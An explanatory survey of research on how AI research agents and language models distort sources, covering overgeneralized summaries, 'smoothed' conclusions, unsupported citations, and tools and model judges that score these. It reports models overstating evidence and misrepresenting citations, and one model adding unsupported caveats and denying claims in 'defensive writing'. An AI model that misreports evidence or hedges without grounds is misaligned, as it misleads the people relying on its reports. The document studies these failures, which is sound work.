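No one seems to have directly replicated Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment on later models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and describes the result as anecdotal.

Two related tests had conflicting results. In the first, *Faithful by Design* (2026), Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the registry records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts prohibited outside information. One person then rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored lowest on avoiding claims that went beyond the trial data, with an average of 1.55. With one rater and so few summaries,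 the exact score means little, but it suggests that the problem persisted.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more favourable results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers to questions about research papers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano produced seven. But answering a specific question gives a model less freedom than writing a summary, and a reviewer looking for distortions might not count a change of tense as one.

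The newest GPT models can also understate claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that each would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o softened 15% of the original claims, and GPT-6-astra softened 38%. GPT-6-astra also explicitly denied 7.9% of the claims as originally stated, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The paper defines "defensive writing" as narrowing or doubting a claim without support in the material supplied.

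In a further test, GPT-5.5, GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all added unsupported qualifications when prompted only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, but almost none when prompted to polish the text. A request for accuracy led most of Peters and Chin-Yee's models to make bolder claims, but led these three to make more cautious ones. The tasks differ, because these three were revising a paragraph rather than summarising a paper, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that the older result applies to a current model.

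Extra caution is not always an error either. Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected the authors' overstated claims or explanations. Most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant.

A builder can find out how a current model behaves by following the procedure that Peters and Chin-Yee propose: have the model summarise some papers, classify the conclusions of the papers and the summaries, and compare the two. The weaknesses of the original experiment suggest some changes:

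1. Choose mostly papers that state their results narrowly, so that the model has room to broaden them, and include some broader ones to detect narrowing.
2. Record changes of tense separately from lost quantities, missing populations and added advice.
3. Compare each summary with the paper's results section as well as its abstract, in case the abstract overclaims.
4. Count unsupported qualifications as well as unsupported generalizations.
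5. Use the prompts and settings of the finished product, and run the test more than once. When Peters and Chin-Yee had ChatGPT-4 summarise the same 100 articles three times, its odds ratios against the articles were about 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0.

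## Checking a report's conclusions against all its cited sources

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a report comparing two ways of training language models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples. The report concluded that reinforcement learning generalizes to new problems, whereas supervised fine-tuning "tends to memorize training data". Singha Roy and colleagues used a model as a judge to compare this conclusion with evidence from all the documents the report cited. The documents contained solid evidence for both halves of the conclusion, but also direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning can generalize and sometimes does better, and that the benefits of reinforcement learning depend on the reward, the starting model and the computing power.

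A checker who compared the conclusion with one well-chosen quotation would have missed this. Several sources may also each support only part of a conclusion. The checker therefore has to work out what each cited source supports before deciding how strongly the report can state its conclusion.

### What counts as smoothing

A report smooths its evidence when its conclusions hide conditions, uncertainty or disagreement in the cited sources. In the instructions for their judge, Singha Roy and colleagues describe a faithful conclusion by three criteria:

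1. It preserves the important conditions.
2. It represents the relevant counterevidence fairly.
3. The details it omits would not meaningfully change what a reader takes from it.

The invented report's conclusion that Drug X is an effective way to prevent stroke in people with high blood pressure fails all three criteria. The conclusion "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke in adults aged 65 to 74, but a trial in patients under 50 found no difference from placebo" meets them, even though it leaves out the size and length of both trials.

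The judge does not penalise a conclusion for failing to mention every finding. It considers only the cited evidence, so a smoothed conclusion may still be true.

### How SmoothScore collects the evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues built the SmoothScore software to measure smoothing. GPT-5-mini first extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. Each is a passage of one to three sentences, including every hedge, the stated scope and any contrast in a neighbouring sentence. If the scope appears only in a heading, the model puts the heading's words in front of the passage. The prompt calls extracting only the assertive half of a hedged statement "the worst possible error". The judge would then blame the report for omitting a qualification it had made.

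The model must also remove attributions such as "X's experiments found that" and "studies show", which could cause a milder form of the same error. Attributing a result to one set of experiments claims less than stating it as a general fact, but without the attribution, the judge may receive nearly the same sentence in both cases. The rule about keeping the stated scope should prevent some of these mistakes.

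For each conclusion, GPT-5-mini then reads the full text of every cited document, once for supporting evidence and once for anything a skeptical reader would raise. It copies the findings word for word and rates their strength from 1 to 5. In the skeptical reading, it separates real counterevidence from two things that may only look like it:

- A finding may confirm a limitation that the conclusion already concedes. If a report calls a method "usually best", evidence that the method sometimes loses is no objection, but evidence that it often loses is.
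- A rival method may have succeeded. This counts against the conclusion only if the conclusion ranks the methods or rules the rival out.

GPT-5-mini next groups the evidence by aspect, such as cost or accuracy. It proposes aspects for each document, merges them into four or five main headings, and files each quotation by its subject, whichever side it favours. The approach follows *Beyond True or False* (Kargupta, Tian and Han, 2025), whose ClaimSpect system breaks a nuanced claim into a hierarchy of aspects and collects the perspectives on each. Grouping helps the judge compare findings on the same point. With a single long list, the judge could easily set a finding about cost against one about accuracy.

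Finally, GPT-5 judges the conclusion using the research question and the grouped evidence. It must weigh findings by how directly they apply and by any signs of quality in the text, not by the number of quotations, so three quotations of the same result count once.

This check takes a lot of reading. Gemini Deep Research, Google's report-writing agent, cited about 39 documents per report in one of the question sets. A report with six conclusions would then have about 234 pairs of conclusion and document, and GPT-5-mini reads each pair three times, including once to propose aspects. A person would probably have to check only the one or two conclusions that readers are most likely to act on.

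### The five-point scale

The judge's score corresponds to the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Repair | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave it | The conclusion is faithful as written, even if a further caveat is possible |
| 2 | Add a caveat | The conclusion needs a limitation or exception, but its scope, certainty and main point stay the same |
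| 3 | Revise | The direction is right, but the scope, certainty, comparison or causal claim must change |
| 4 | Recast | The conclusion must become much narrower or openly mixed |
| 5 | Replace | The evidence calls for a materially different conclusion |

The step from 2 to 3 matters most because a repair at level 3 would lead someone who had accepted the original to a materially different conclusion, while a repair at level 2 leaves a reader's view largely the same. Singha Roy and colleagues count scores of 3 or more as material smoothing.

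GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 3 for describing language as a "universal" interface for vision. CLIP, a model in its sources, identifies images from written descriptions but struggles with counting and fine distinctions. Sonnet 5's conclusion about reinforcement learning scored 4 because the evidence on both training methods is mixed. QUEST, an open research agent, scored 5 for claiming that prompting a language model "outperforms static ML methods" at managing certain mobile networks. The evidence showed that such prompting could beat simple heuristics, but not that it beat other machine-learning methods.

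The judge's prompt contains two methods for choosing a score, and they can give different answers. In one part, the judge must apply the repair test. In a later part, the repairs follow from the score, and the judge must choose the score by comparing the evidence for and against the conclusion. If the opposing evidence is narrower or less direct than the support, the score is 2, and if it is as direct and as broad, the score is 3. For example, a conclusion that extends a result to patients nobody has studied needs revision, so it gets a 3 under the repair test. But if no source contradicts it, comparing the evidence points to a 1.

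### An example from reinforcement learning

Singha Roy and colleagues follow one conclusion from a report through every step. The report was meant to answer whether reinforcement learning would become the mainstream way to improve reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for using it, and whether developers could abandon certain other techniques. Its conclusion was that reinforcement learning, especially with verifiable rewards, "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training". A reward is verifiable when a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems.

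GPT-5-mini extracted 61 supporting findings, including one that reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The skeptical reading produced 77 findings. One was that a team had built a strong reasoning model by training on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Another was that the DeepSeek model performed poorly at writing and at answering general questions.

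The merged hierarchy had three main aspects: how well and where the method works, how much it depends on a reliable checker, and how practical it is to adopt. Only one heading, gains in tasks with objective checks, had more supporting findings than objections (31 to 9).

A majority vote would have gone against the conclusion, but the judge gave it a 2. Most of the objections show that reinforcement learning does not work everywhere or that other methods also work, which does not contradict the report's claim that it is "a mainstream component". The judge asked for a caveat because the method needs a reliable way to check answers and takes a lot of computing. The corrected conclusion could read, "Reinforcement learning will become a mainstream component of training for reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check."

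A score of 1 would also be defensible, because the judge's rules allow a claim to leave out exceptions that its wording already permits, and a "mainstream" method can have many exceptions. The boundary between 1 and 2 is somewhat unclear, so it makes sense to pay more attention to the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems. Four were general models with a web search tool: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others were Gemini Deep Research and two open agents, QUEST and DR Tulu.

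The 125 questions came from four existing benchmarks. The researchers used all 65 questions from ResearcherBench and 25 expert-written questions from ScholarQA-CS2. From two larger sets, they kept only the 35 questions that required synthesizing the literature and had no single correct answer. The results therefore apply to open questions, where smoothing is easiest, and not to requests for a date or a definition.

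Every system smoothed a substantial share of its conclusions, with at least 22% scoring 3 or more on each question set. According to the paper's text, that share was 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Average scores across the four question sets ranged from 1.66 to 1.95 for Luna and from 2.20 to 2.42 for Opus 5.5.

An average score just under 2, which suggests only occasional missing caveats, can hide more serious faults. On 61 ResearcherBench questions, Luna averaged 1.95, but 29% of its conclusions scored 3 or more. Luna's reports had nearly seven extracted conclusions each, so if those higher-scoring conclusions were spread at random, about nine in ten reports would contain at least one. They are probably somewhat clustered, so the true share may be lower.

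Extreme distortions were rare for the two systems with a published breakdown on these questions. 3.4% of Luna's conclusions and 6.1% of Sonnet 5's scored 4, and none scored 5. Sonnet 5's average was higher, at 2.54, mainly because 55% of its conclusions scored 3. A typical faulty conclusion in these reports is roughly right but too broad or too certain.

Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. Such a question assumes that one is better, and the system may drop qualifications to justify its choice. Asked to compare two ways of building models that handle both images and text, Luna called one "more promising" and scored 4, because several cited studies favoured the other or a mixture of the two. They also noticed more smoothing when a question asked for an overview of a topic, as systems merged several results or stretched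 one result to cover the field. These observations come from reading the reports, not from a controlled comparison.

### Report length and number of sources

Long reports might smooth less because they have room for qualifications, and reports with many sources might smooth more because they have more to reconcile. Singha Roy and colleagues tested both ideas, first by comparing the 28 averages, one for each system on each question set, and then by comparing reports by the same system on the same question set.

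| Feature | Correlation across systems | Correlation within a system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cited documents | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Length of report | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Number of conclusions | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Length of conclusion | +0.43 | +0.02 |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to +1. Systems that cite more documents tend to smooth more, although this correlation just misses statistical significance. But any one system smooths about as much in reports that cite many documents as in reports that cite few. Gemini Deep Research probably accounts for much of the pattern across systems, because it cites the most documents on every question set and has very high smoothing scores.

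Report length is the only feature consistently associated with smoothing within systems. All seven correlations are positive but small. The combined correlation of +0.12 is statistically significant but would explain only about 1% of the variation in rank, so asking a system for a shorter report is unlikely to help much. The pattern also doesn't always hold between systems. On ResearcherBench, Opus 5.5 smoothed more than Luna, although its reports were shorter (a median of 1,328 words versus 1,828).

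The result for conclusion length contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that longer claims were less often fully supported. Their judge required evidence for every point, whereas SmoothScore's judge considers the overall takeaway, so an unsupported detail in a long conclusion may not affect the score.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions using the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written each one. The table shows how closely the other annotator and three model judges agreed with Annotator 1.

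| Measure of agreement | Annotator 2 | GPT-5, the main judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 58% | 56% | 27% | 19% |
| Within one point | 96% | 93% | 74% | 56% |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

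$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The version of alpha used here penalizes a three-point difference more than a one-point difference. Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that added a point to every score would keep a perfect ρ but have a lower alpha.

The coefficients above come from the table in the paper's appendix. The accompanying text gives lower alphas for the same four comparisons (0.64, 0.62, 0.36 and 0.04) and a ρ of 0.60 instead of 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both sets of figures, GPT-5 agrees with Annotator 1 about as well as the second annotator does, and the other two models agree much less.

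Even people agree only modestly on individual conclusions. Annotator 1 gave at least 3 to 62% of the conclusions to which GPT-5 gave at least 3, so someone who uses SmoothScore to find faulty conclusions can expect to disagree with more than a third of its warnings. Multiplying the published rates by 0.62 would be wrong, because that figure leaves out any conclusions that the annotator flagged and GPT-5 passed.

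The average scores for each system reveal a further problem.

| Scorer | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All the scorers ranked the systems in the same order, but GPT-5 gave Luna a better score than the annotator did and gave the other two worse scores. The gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research is 0.75 points in the annotator's scores and 1.33 in GPT-5's, so the published results may exaggerate how much better Luna is. The gap is even larger with the Google and Anthropic models as judges, at about 1.5 points each, which is evidence against the explanation that GPT-5 favoured another OpenAI model.

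The level of smoothing is less certain than the ranking of the systems. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been the main judge, Luna's average on this sample would have been close to 3 instead of below 2. A claim such as "at least 22% of conclusions are materially smoothed" therefore depends on using GPT-5 as the main judge, a choice the human scores support better than the alternatives. Even the ranking has had only a limited test, because the sample covers three of the seven systems, which can be ranked in only six ways, and includes no conclusions from either Claude model.

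### Testing the extracted evidence

A judge can agree with people about the scores even if the earlier steps extracted poor evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore tested whether the extracted evidence was useful for another task. They used the scoring guides from *ResearcherBench*, which Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compiled from laboratory discussions, interviews with researchers and scientific forums. For each question, experts listed the insights a good answer should contain and weighted them by importance. A model then checks which insights a report covers.

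Luna and Sonnet 5 each revised their ResearcherBench reports without searching the web, using either no extra material, the full text of the cited documents, or only the evidence that SmoothScore had extracted. GPT-5 scored the results.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| Revised with no extra material | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Revised with the cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
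| Revised with SmoothScore's evidence | +4.4 | +12.0 |

Revision with the extracted evidence did at least as well as revision with the full documents, using about 11,000 tokens of material instead of 117,000 for Luna and 65,000 instead of 324,000 for Sonnet 5. The reports' added length explains little of the gain, since revision with no extra material made them about one and a half times as long but barely raised their scores. Length could explain part of the difference between the last two rows for Sonnet 5, whose reports grew to 2.9 times their original length with the extracted evidence and 2.4 times with the full documents.

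These scores measure coverage, which the smoothing judge is designed to ignore. A report that overstated every insight on the experts' list could therefore outscore a short, carefully qualified report that left several out. The test shows that SmoothScore extracts information that experts consider important. It doesn't show that the revised reports were less smoothed, or that the software found the right counterevidence for each conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't check the evidence against the claims.

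### ConflictScore: counting documents on each side

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) address disagreement between sources more directly in *ConflictScore*. They asked Perplexity, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It retrieved several documents, some describing exceptions such as allergies, but replied that "it is strongly recommended that everyone gets vaccinated". Under many older measures, this answer would count as supported because a claim needs support from only one document.

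ConflictScore divides an answer into short factual claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. A claim is in conflict if it has at least one document on each side. One measure, CS-C, is the share of claims in conflict. The other, CS-R, uses the balance between the sides. If $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents for a claim and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones, the claim's ratio is

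$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|},$$

and CS-R is the average ratio over all claims. With three supporting documents and one contradicting document, the ratio is 0.25. Lower scores are better on both measures. A claim that every relevant document contradicts is not in conflict and does not raise CS-C, but its ratio is 1, so CS-R does register it.

Liu and colleagues count a document that supports only part of a claim as supporting it, in order to reward balanced statements. If an answer recommends vaccination for most people but mentions exceptions, documents about the recommendation support one part and documents about the exceptions support the other, so there is no conflict.

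The partial-support rule also hides one of the patterns of smoothing that Singha Roy and colleagues describe. In the report that combined three techniques for making a large model cheaper to run, each cited document could support the part about its own technique. ConflictScore would then count every document as supporting and find no conflict, even though none of them tested the combination. Singha Roy and colleagues note more generally that a claim can omit important information even when every cited document supports it. Removing the rule raised conflict-detection accuracy only from 92% to 93% in a test on 100 examples, but those examples tested for contradictions, not unsupported combinations.

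ConflictScore detects plain contradictions well. Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents, a little over half of them in conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93.5% correctly and found 90% of the conflicts. The researchers traced 28 of the 50 errors they examined to wrong or outdated labels, so the true accuracy may be higher. But about four-fifths of the examples come from sets built around altered passages or different things with the same name. In one, the documents disagree about the year a university was founded. Conflicts in research reports are often less obvious, as when two studies reach different results because they tested different patients. The other fifth comes from web pages that disagree about contentious questions, and accuracy there was 91.7%.

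Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. With a plain prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims were in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute statements and point out disagreements lowered this by about one percentage point for two of the models and raised it by two for the third. The models may have largely ignored the instructions, but ConflictScore may also have missed some improvement. If a report states that one source found a benefit and another found none, ConflictScore can split the sentence into two short claims, each with a document against it, so a balanced sentence may score badly. SmoothScore avoids this by keeping the whole conclusion together with its qualifications.

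ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, so one unreliable web page can cause a sound claim to be marked as conflicting. SmoothScore's judge can discount weak evidence, but only if the text contains signs that it is weak. However, the judge's assessment of an entire body of evidence is harder for people to check than a label of "supports" or "contradicts".

Telling a model which claims are in conflict can still help it correct its answers. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions about common misconceptions, told them which claims were in conflict, and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points compared with ordinary answers based on search results. Where ConflictScore had found conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made 2% to 4% of the right ones wrong. One model dropped its correct answer that chewing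 gum is legal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are illegal, because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

### Evidence the report never cited

A conclusion can fit all its cited sources and still mislead if the agent found a one-sided set. An early result may lead the agent to search for similar ones and stop before finding any counterevidence. SmoothScore would score such a report well because its judge treats the cited evidence as complete.

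Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how much the order of search results affects which studies a model reads. They took 200 questions from medical systematic reviews and scored each of the 3,169 candidate studies from −1 to +1 according to which side of the question it favoured. Two models then searched the same studies with either the supporting or the opposing ones listed first. The average score of the studies the models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

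Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that predicts the score of every candidate study and adjusts for the probability that the agent would open each one. It reduced the difference between the two orders to 0.15, and the average error against the full set of studies from 0.174 to 0.158. The correction needs a fixed list of candidate documents and a record of the agent's selection probabilities, so someone who has only the finished report can't apply it.

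A checker can instead look for an independent synthesis. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of health research. Depending on the system and test conditions, 55% to 75% of the conclusions from three deep research agents contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Nearly all contained at least one fact the review did not support. An unsupported fact may still be correct, since a review covers a limited question and can be out of date, but a contradiction gives the checker a specific point to investigate.

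## Scoring partial support across a whole report

A checker who has judged every claim in a report can combine the verdicts into a single score, but the score depends on how much credit a partly supported claim receives.

Suppose two invented reports make 100 claims each. Report A has 60 claims with full support, 30 with partial support and 10 with none. Report B has 50 with full support and 50 with partial support. One published scale awards 1 point for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. Both reports then average 0.5:

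$$A: \frac{60 - 10}{100} = 0.5 \qquad B: \frac{50 - 0}{100} = 0.5$$

But A is ahead on strict support (60% to 50%), and B is ahead on lenient support (100% to 90%).

These measures differ only in the credit they give for partial support. If a fully supported claim earns 1 point, an unsupported claim 0 and a partly supported claim $w$, the totals are $60 + 30w$ for A and $50 + 50w$ for B. A scores higher when $w$ is below 0.5, and B when it is above. The scale from −1 to 1 puts partial support halfway between the other two verdicts, which is equivalent to $w = 0.5$, so the reports tie.

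No value of $w$ suits every reader. An editor has 40 claims to repair in A and 50 in B, but A's ten unsupported claims may take the longest, because each needs new evidence or must be deleted. Publishing all three counts is therefore better, since anyone can calculate the other measures from them.

### How the measure changes the winner

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used the scale from −1 to 1 to compare four commercial systems. Each system wrote one report on each of 100 questions, chosen to reflect what users ask Qwen's deep research agent. GPT-4o then compared every claim with each source cited for it. The paper gives the average score, $S$, and the strict support rate, $F$. The unsupported share is $F - S$, so the lenient rate is $1 - F + S$.

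| System | Strict support | Average score | Lenient support (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 0.49 | 78% |
| Qwen | 69% | 0.55 | 86% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 0.42 | 86% |
| Gemini | 55% | 0.46 | 91% |

OpenAI ranks first on strict support and last on lenient support. Gemini ranks last on strict support and first on lenient support, and Qwen has the best average.

Percentages also don't show how many unsupported claims a report contains. OpenAI's reports had about 109 pairs of claim and source on average, and Perplexity's much shorter reports had about 25. A typical OpenAI report therefore had roughly 24 unsupported pairs, and a typical Perplexity report had three or four.

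The boundary between full and partial support can also depend on the judge. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) had three open-weight models research unsolved biomedical questions. About 0.7% of their 4,863 citations pointed to records that did not exist. GLM-5.1 then compared 4,649 of the real citations with the titles and abstracts of the cited works. It found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. Strict support is therefore 37.4%, and lenient support, which also counts partial support, is 84.1%.

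When Claude Opus 4.7 judged nearly the same set of citations, it found no support for 10.6% and partial support for 28.1%, leaving about 61% with full support. Changing the judge raised the share with at least partial support by about 5 percentage points and the share with full support by about 24.

A rating of "partly supported" can also include serious faults. Jeong had 25 partly supported citations judged again under a stricter rule, which rejected evidence that was tangential, came from the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. Ten of the 25 were then rated unsupported. The sample is small, but a claim that applies a result to the wrong patients needs more than a minor correction.

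### Scores with only two levels

Some evaluations have no middle category. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions and scored each claim-citation pair 1 or 0. A pair scores 0 even when the cited page only omits a fact, so a sentence should get no credit if the page lacks one of its figures. This makes the measure closer to strict support than to lenient support.

The rule helps explain why many working, relevant links fail the factual check. For GPT-5.4, nearly every link worked and 93.7% of pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of pairs passed the factual check. A page that is on topic and supports most of a sentence passes the relevance check but can still fail the factual one.

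Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to public search engines and deep research agents. They built two tables for each answer, one marking which sources each statement cites and the other marking which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that appear in both tables:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{citations to a source that supports the statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

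The model judge can answer "full", "partial" or "none", but the support table records only yes or no. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do not explain whether "partial" counts as yes or no, so readers can't tell whether the scoring is strict or lenient.

They also report the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, including sources the statement doesn't cite. Perplexity's deep research agent had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported. The two measures can differ because citation accuracy covers only statements with citations, and this agent averaged 0.2 citations per statement.

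Even so, the two figures are hard to reconcile, because the averages imply about six citations per answer, three or four of them accurate, but less than one supported relevant statement. The percentages of relevant and unsupported statements also add up to exactly 100 for three systems, including GPT-5's deep research agent, which did best overall, although nothing in the definitions requires this. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The definitions are useful for designing a check, but the exact percentages should be read with caution.

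The table compares the four scoring rules.

| Evaluation | What gets a score | How partial support counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Each pair of claim and source | As the middle score | 55–71% strict support |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each pair of claim and citation | No separate category | 39–77% accuracy for the stronger models |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Each pair of statement and source | Not stated | 39–79% citation accuracy for deep research agents |
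| Jeong | Each citation to a real record | As a separate category | 37.4% full and 46.7% partial support |

The rows differ in their systems, questions and scoring rules, so a higher percentage in one row doesn't mean that its systems cited more faithfully. Zhang and colleagues' strict and lenient rates, for which each claim is scored against all its quotations together, aren't comparable with these percentages either.

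### Accuracy as the number of tool calls rises

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching leads to better citations. They varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, for two models. The table shows the share of pairs that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
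| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The paper's abstract gives an average fall in accuracy of about 42%, but this is the mean of two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. An average of only two such different results is a poor guide to how much a third model's accuracy would fall.

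The researchers attribute the fall to information overload: a model matches facts to sources less reliably as the number of sources grows. That is plausible, but the scoring rule may also contribute. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model that searches more also writes longer passages between citations, the judge will check more sentences against pages cited only for a later sentence. More searching may also produce more sentences that combine several pages, none of which supports the whole sentence. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

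Some of the samples may also be small. For example, Opus 4.6's scores at 10 tool calls, 92.3% for relevance and 74.4% for accuracy, would be consistent with 36 and 29 out of 39 pairs. Both models' scores generally decline, but GPT-5.4's sudden drop between 100 and 150 calls could be partly chance.

### Deciding what to count

Suppose every claim in reports A and B is a sentence with two points, and partial support means that the evidence covers one of them. If the checker splits the sentences and scores each point separately, each report has 200 points, 150 of them supported. Both reports now score 75%, so A loses its lead in strict support even though neither report's text has changed.

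Splitting a sentence into separate claims shows which part needs correcting, but it can remove a limit that applied to the whole sentence. For example, software might split "In adults aged 65 to 74, Drug X lowered the risk of stroke and shortened hospital stays" into two claims, the second of which is "Drug X shortened hospital stays". The checker would then count this overgeneralization against the report, although the software introduced it.

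Extraction software can also pick up text that isn't a claim at all. In Jeong's first pass, about 11% of the extracted claims were only fragments of references, and the judge tended to mark them as unsupported because they contained nothing to assess.

A safer method is to give the whole sentence a verdict and list the unsupported parts beside it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole for a similar reason and gives each one the label of its weakest part, so a sentence with four sound points and one doubtful one is labelled doubtful.

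A claim may cite several sources that each support only part of it. For example, a report might state that Drug X lowers the risk of stroke and costs $40 a month, citing a trial for the effect and a price list for the cost. Fan and colleagues would compare the claim with each source separately and could record two cases of partial support, even though the sources together fully support it.

Judging a claim against all its citations together has the opposite weakness, since a claim with one good citation and five irrelevant ones passes. Jeong found that answers could meet a requirement for real supporting evidence and still contain a citation that supported nothing. Of those answers, 73% also had a citation that did support its claim. The checker can judge the citations together, then remove any that add nothing.

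**Uncited claims.** Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 60 of them, and the sources fully support 48. Its strict rate is 80% if the checker counts only cited claims and 48% if the checker counts all 100. Counting only cited claims rewards a writer who leaves the doubtful ones uncited. But some sentences need no citation, such as transitions and summaries of already supported claims. A fair checker would exclude those, count the other uncited claims as unsupported, and state how many there were.

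### Weighting and sampling

An error in a report's main recommendation matters more than one in a background detail. Jeong deals with this in a separate checklist for scoring whole answers. Each checklist has five to eight items with an importance weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3, and a verdict $v_i$ of 1, 0.5 or 0:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For a question about treating Alzheimer's disease by improving the brain's waste-clearance system, naming a relevant mechanism has a weight of 2. Acknowledging that no therapy aimed at this system has entered clinical trials for the disease has a weight of 3.

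A checker can use the same formula for claims, but with modest weights, the score may not fall much when the most important claims lack support. Suppose five of report A's 100 claims are central and have a weight of 3, while the rest have a weight of 1. If all five have full support, A's weighted strict rate is 70/110, or 64%. If all five are unsupported, it is 60/110, or 55%. Because the difference is only nine points, it is better to list the verdicts on the central claims separately.

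Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the verdicts. Jeong fixed each checklist before grading began, and the rank correlation between model judges was 0.82, up from 0.35 with free-form scoring.

A combined rate for several systems or reports also depends on how each is weighted. Jeong's 15.9% unsupported rate pools all 4,649 citations, of which DeepSeek-V4 produced 3,342. If the three models are weighted equally, the rate is about 30%, largely because GLM-5.1 had a rate of 56.7% on only 97 citations. Pooling claims from several reports likewise gives the longest report the most influence.

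A checker who doesn't have time to check every claim can check a random sample. With 40 of report A's 100 claims, the checker could estimate its strict rate to within about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too imprecise to separate A's 60% from B's 50%. If A contained one dangerous error, the sample would have a 60% chance of missing it.

Huang and colleagues instead chose 40 claims per report based on importance and risk of error. This makes good use of an expert's time, but the error rate among risky claims will probably be higher than the rate for the whole report. A checker can examine every central claim and a random sample of the others, then report the two results separately.

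### How reliable are the verdicts?

Researchers often test a model judge by comparing it with people, and the result depends on what they compare. Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports and adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores were close to theirs. The remaining difference averaged 0.29 points per report on a scale two points wide, whereas the best and worst systems differ by only 0.13. Averaging over 100 reports would largely cancel out random errors, but not a bias towards one system's style. All 120 reports came from Qwen's agent, so agreement may be lower for other systems. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

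Comparing average scores can also hide mistakes on individual claims. A judge that wrongly accepts one claim and wrongly rejects another will still give the report the right average. The judge's prompt lists details to watch for, such as times, places, people and quantities, but doesn't mention hedges.

In a study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, two annotators checked 100 of the model judge's individual verdicts, and the correlation between the annotators and the judge was 0.62. If the annotators and the judge each found support in half the cases, they would have agreed on 81% of them. The study relied on about 80,000 such verdicts, and the researchers describe using a model judge as a limitation.

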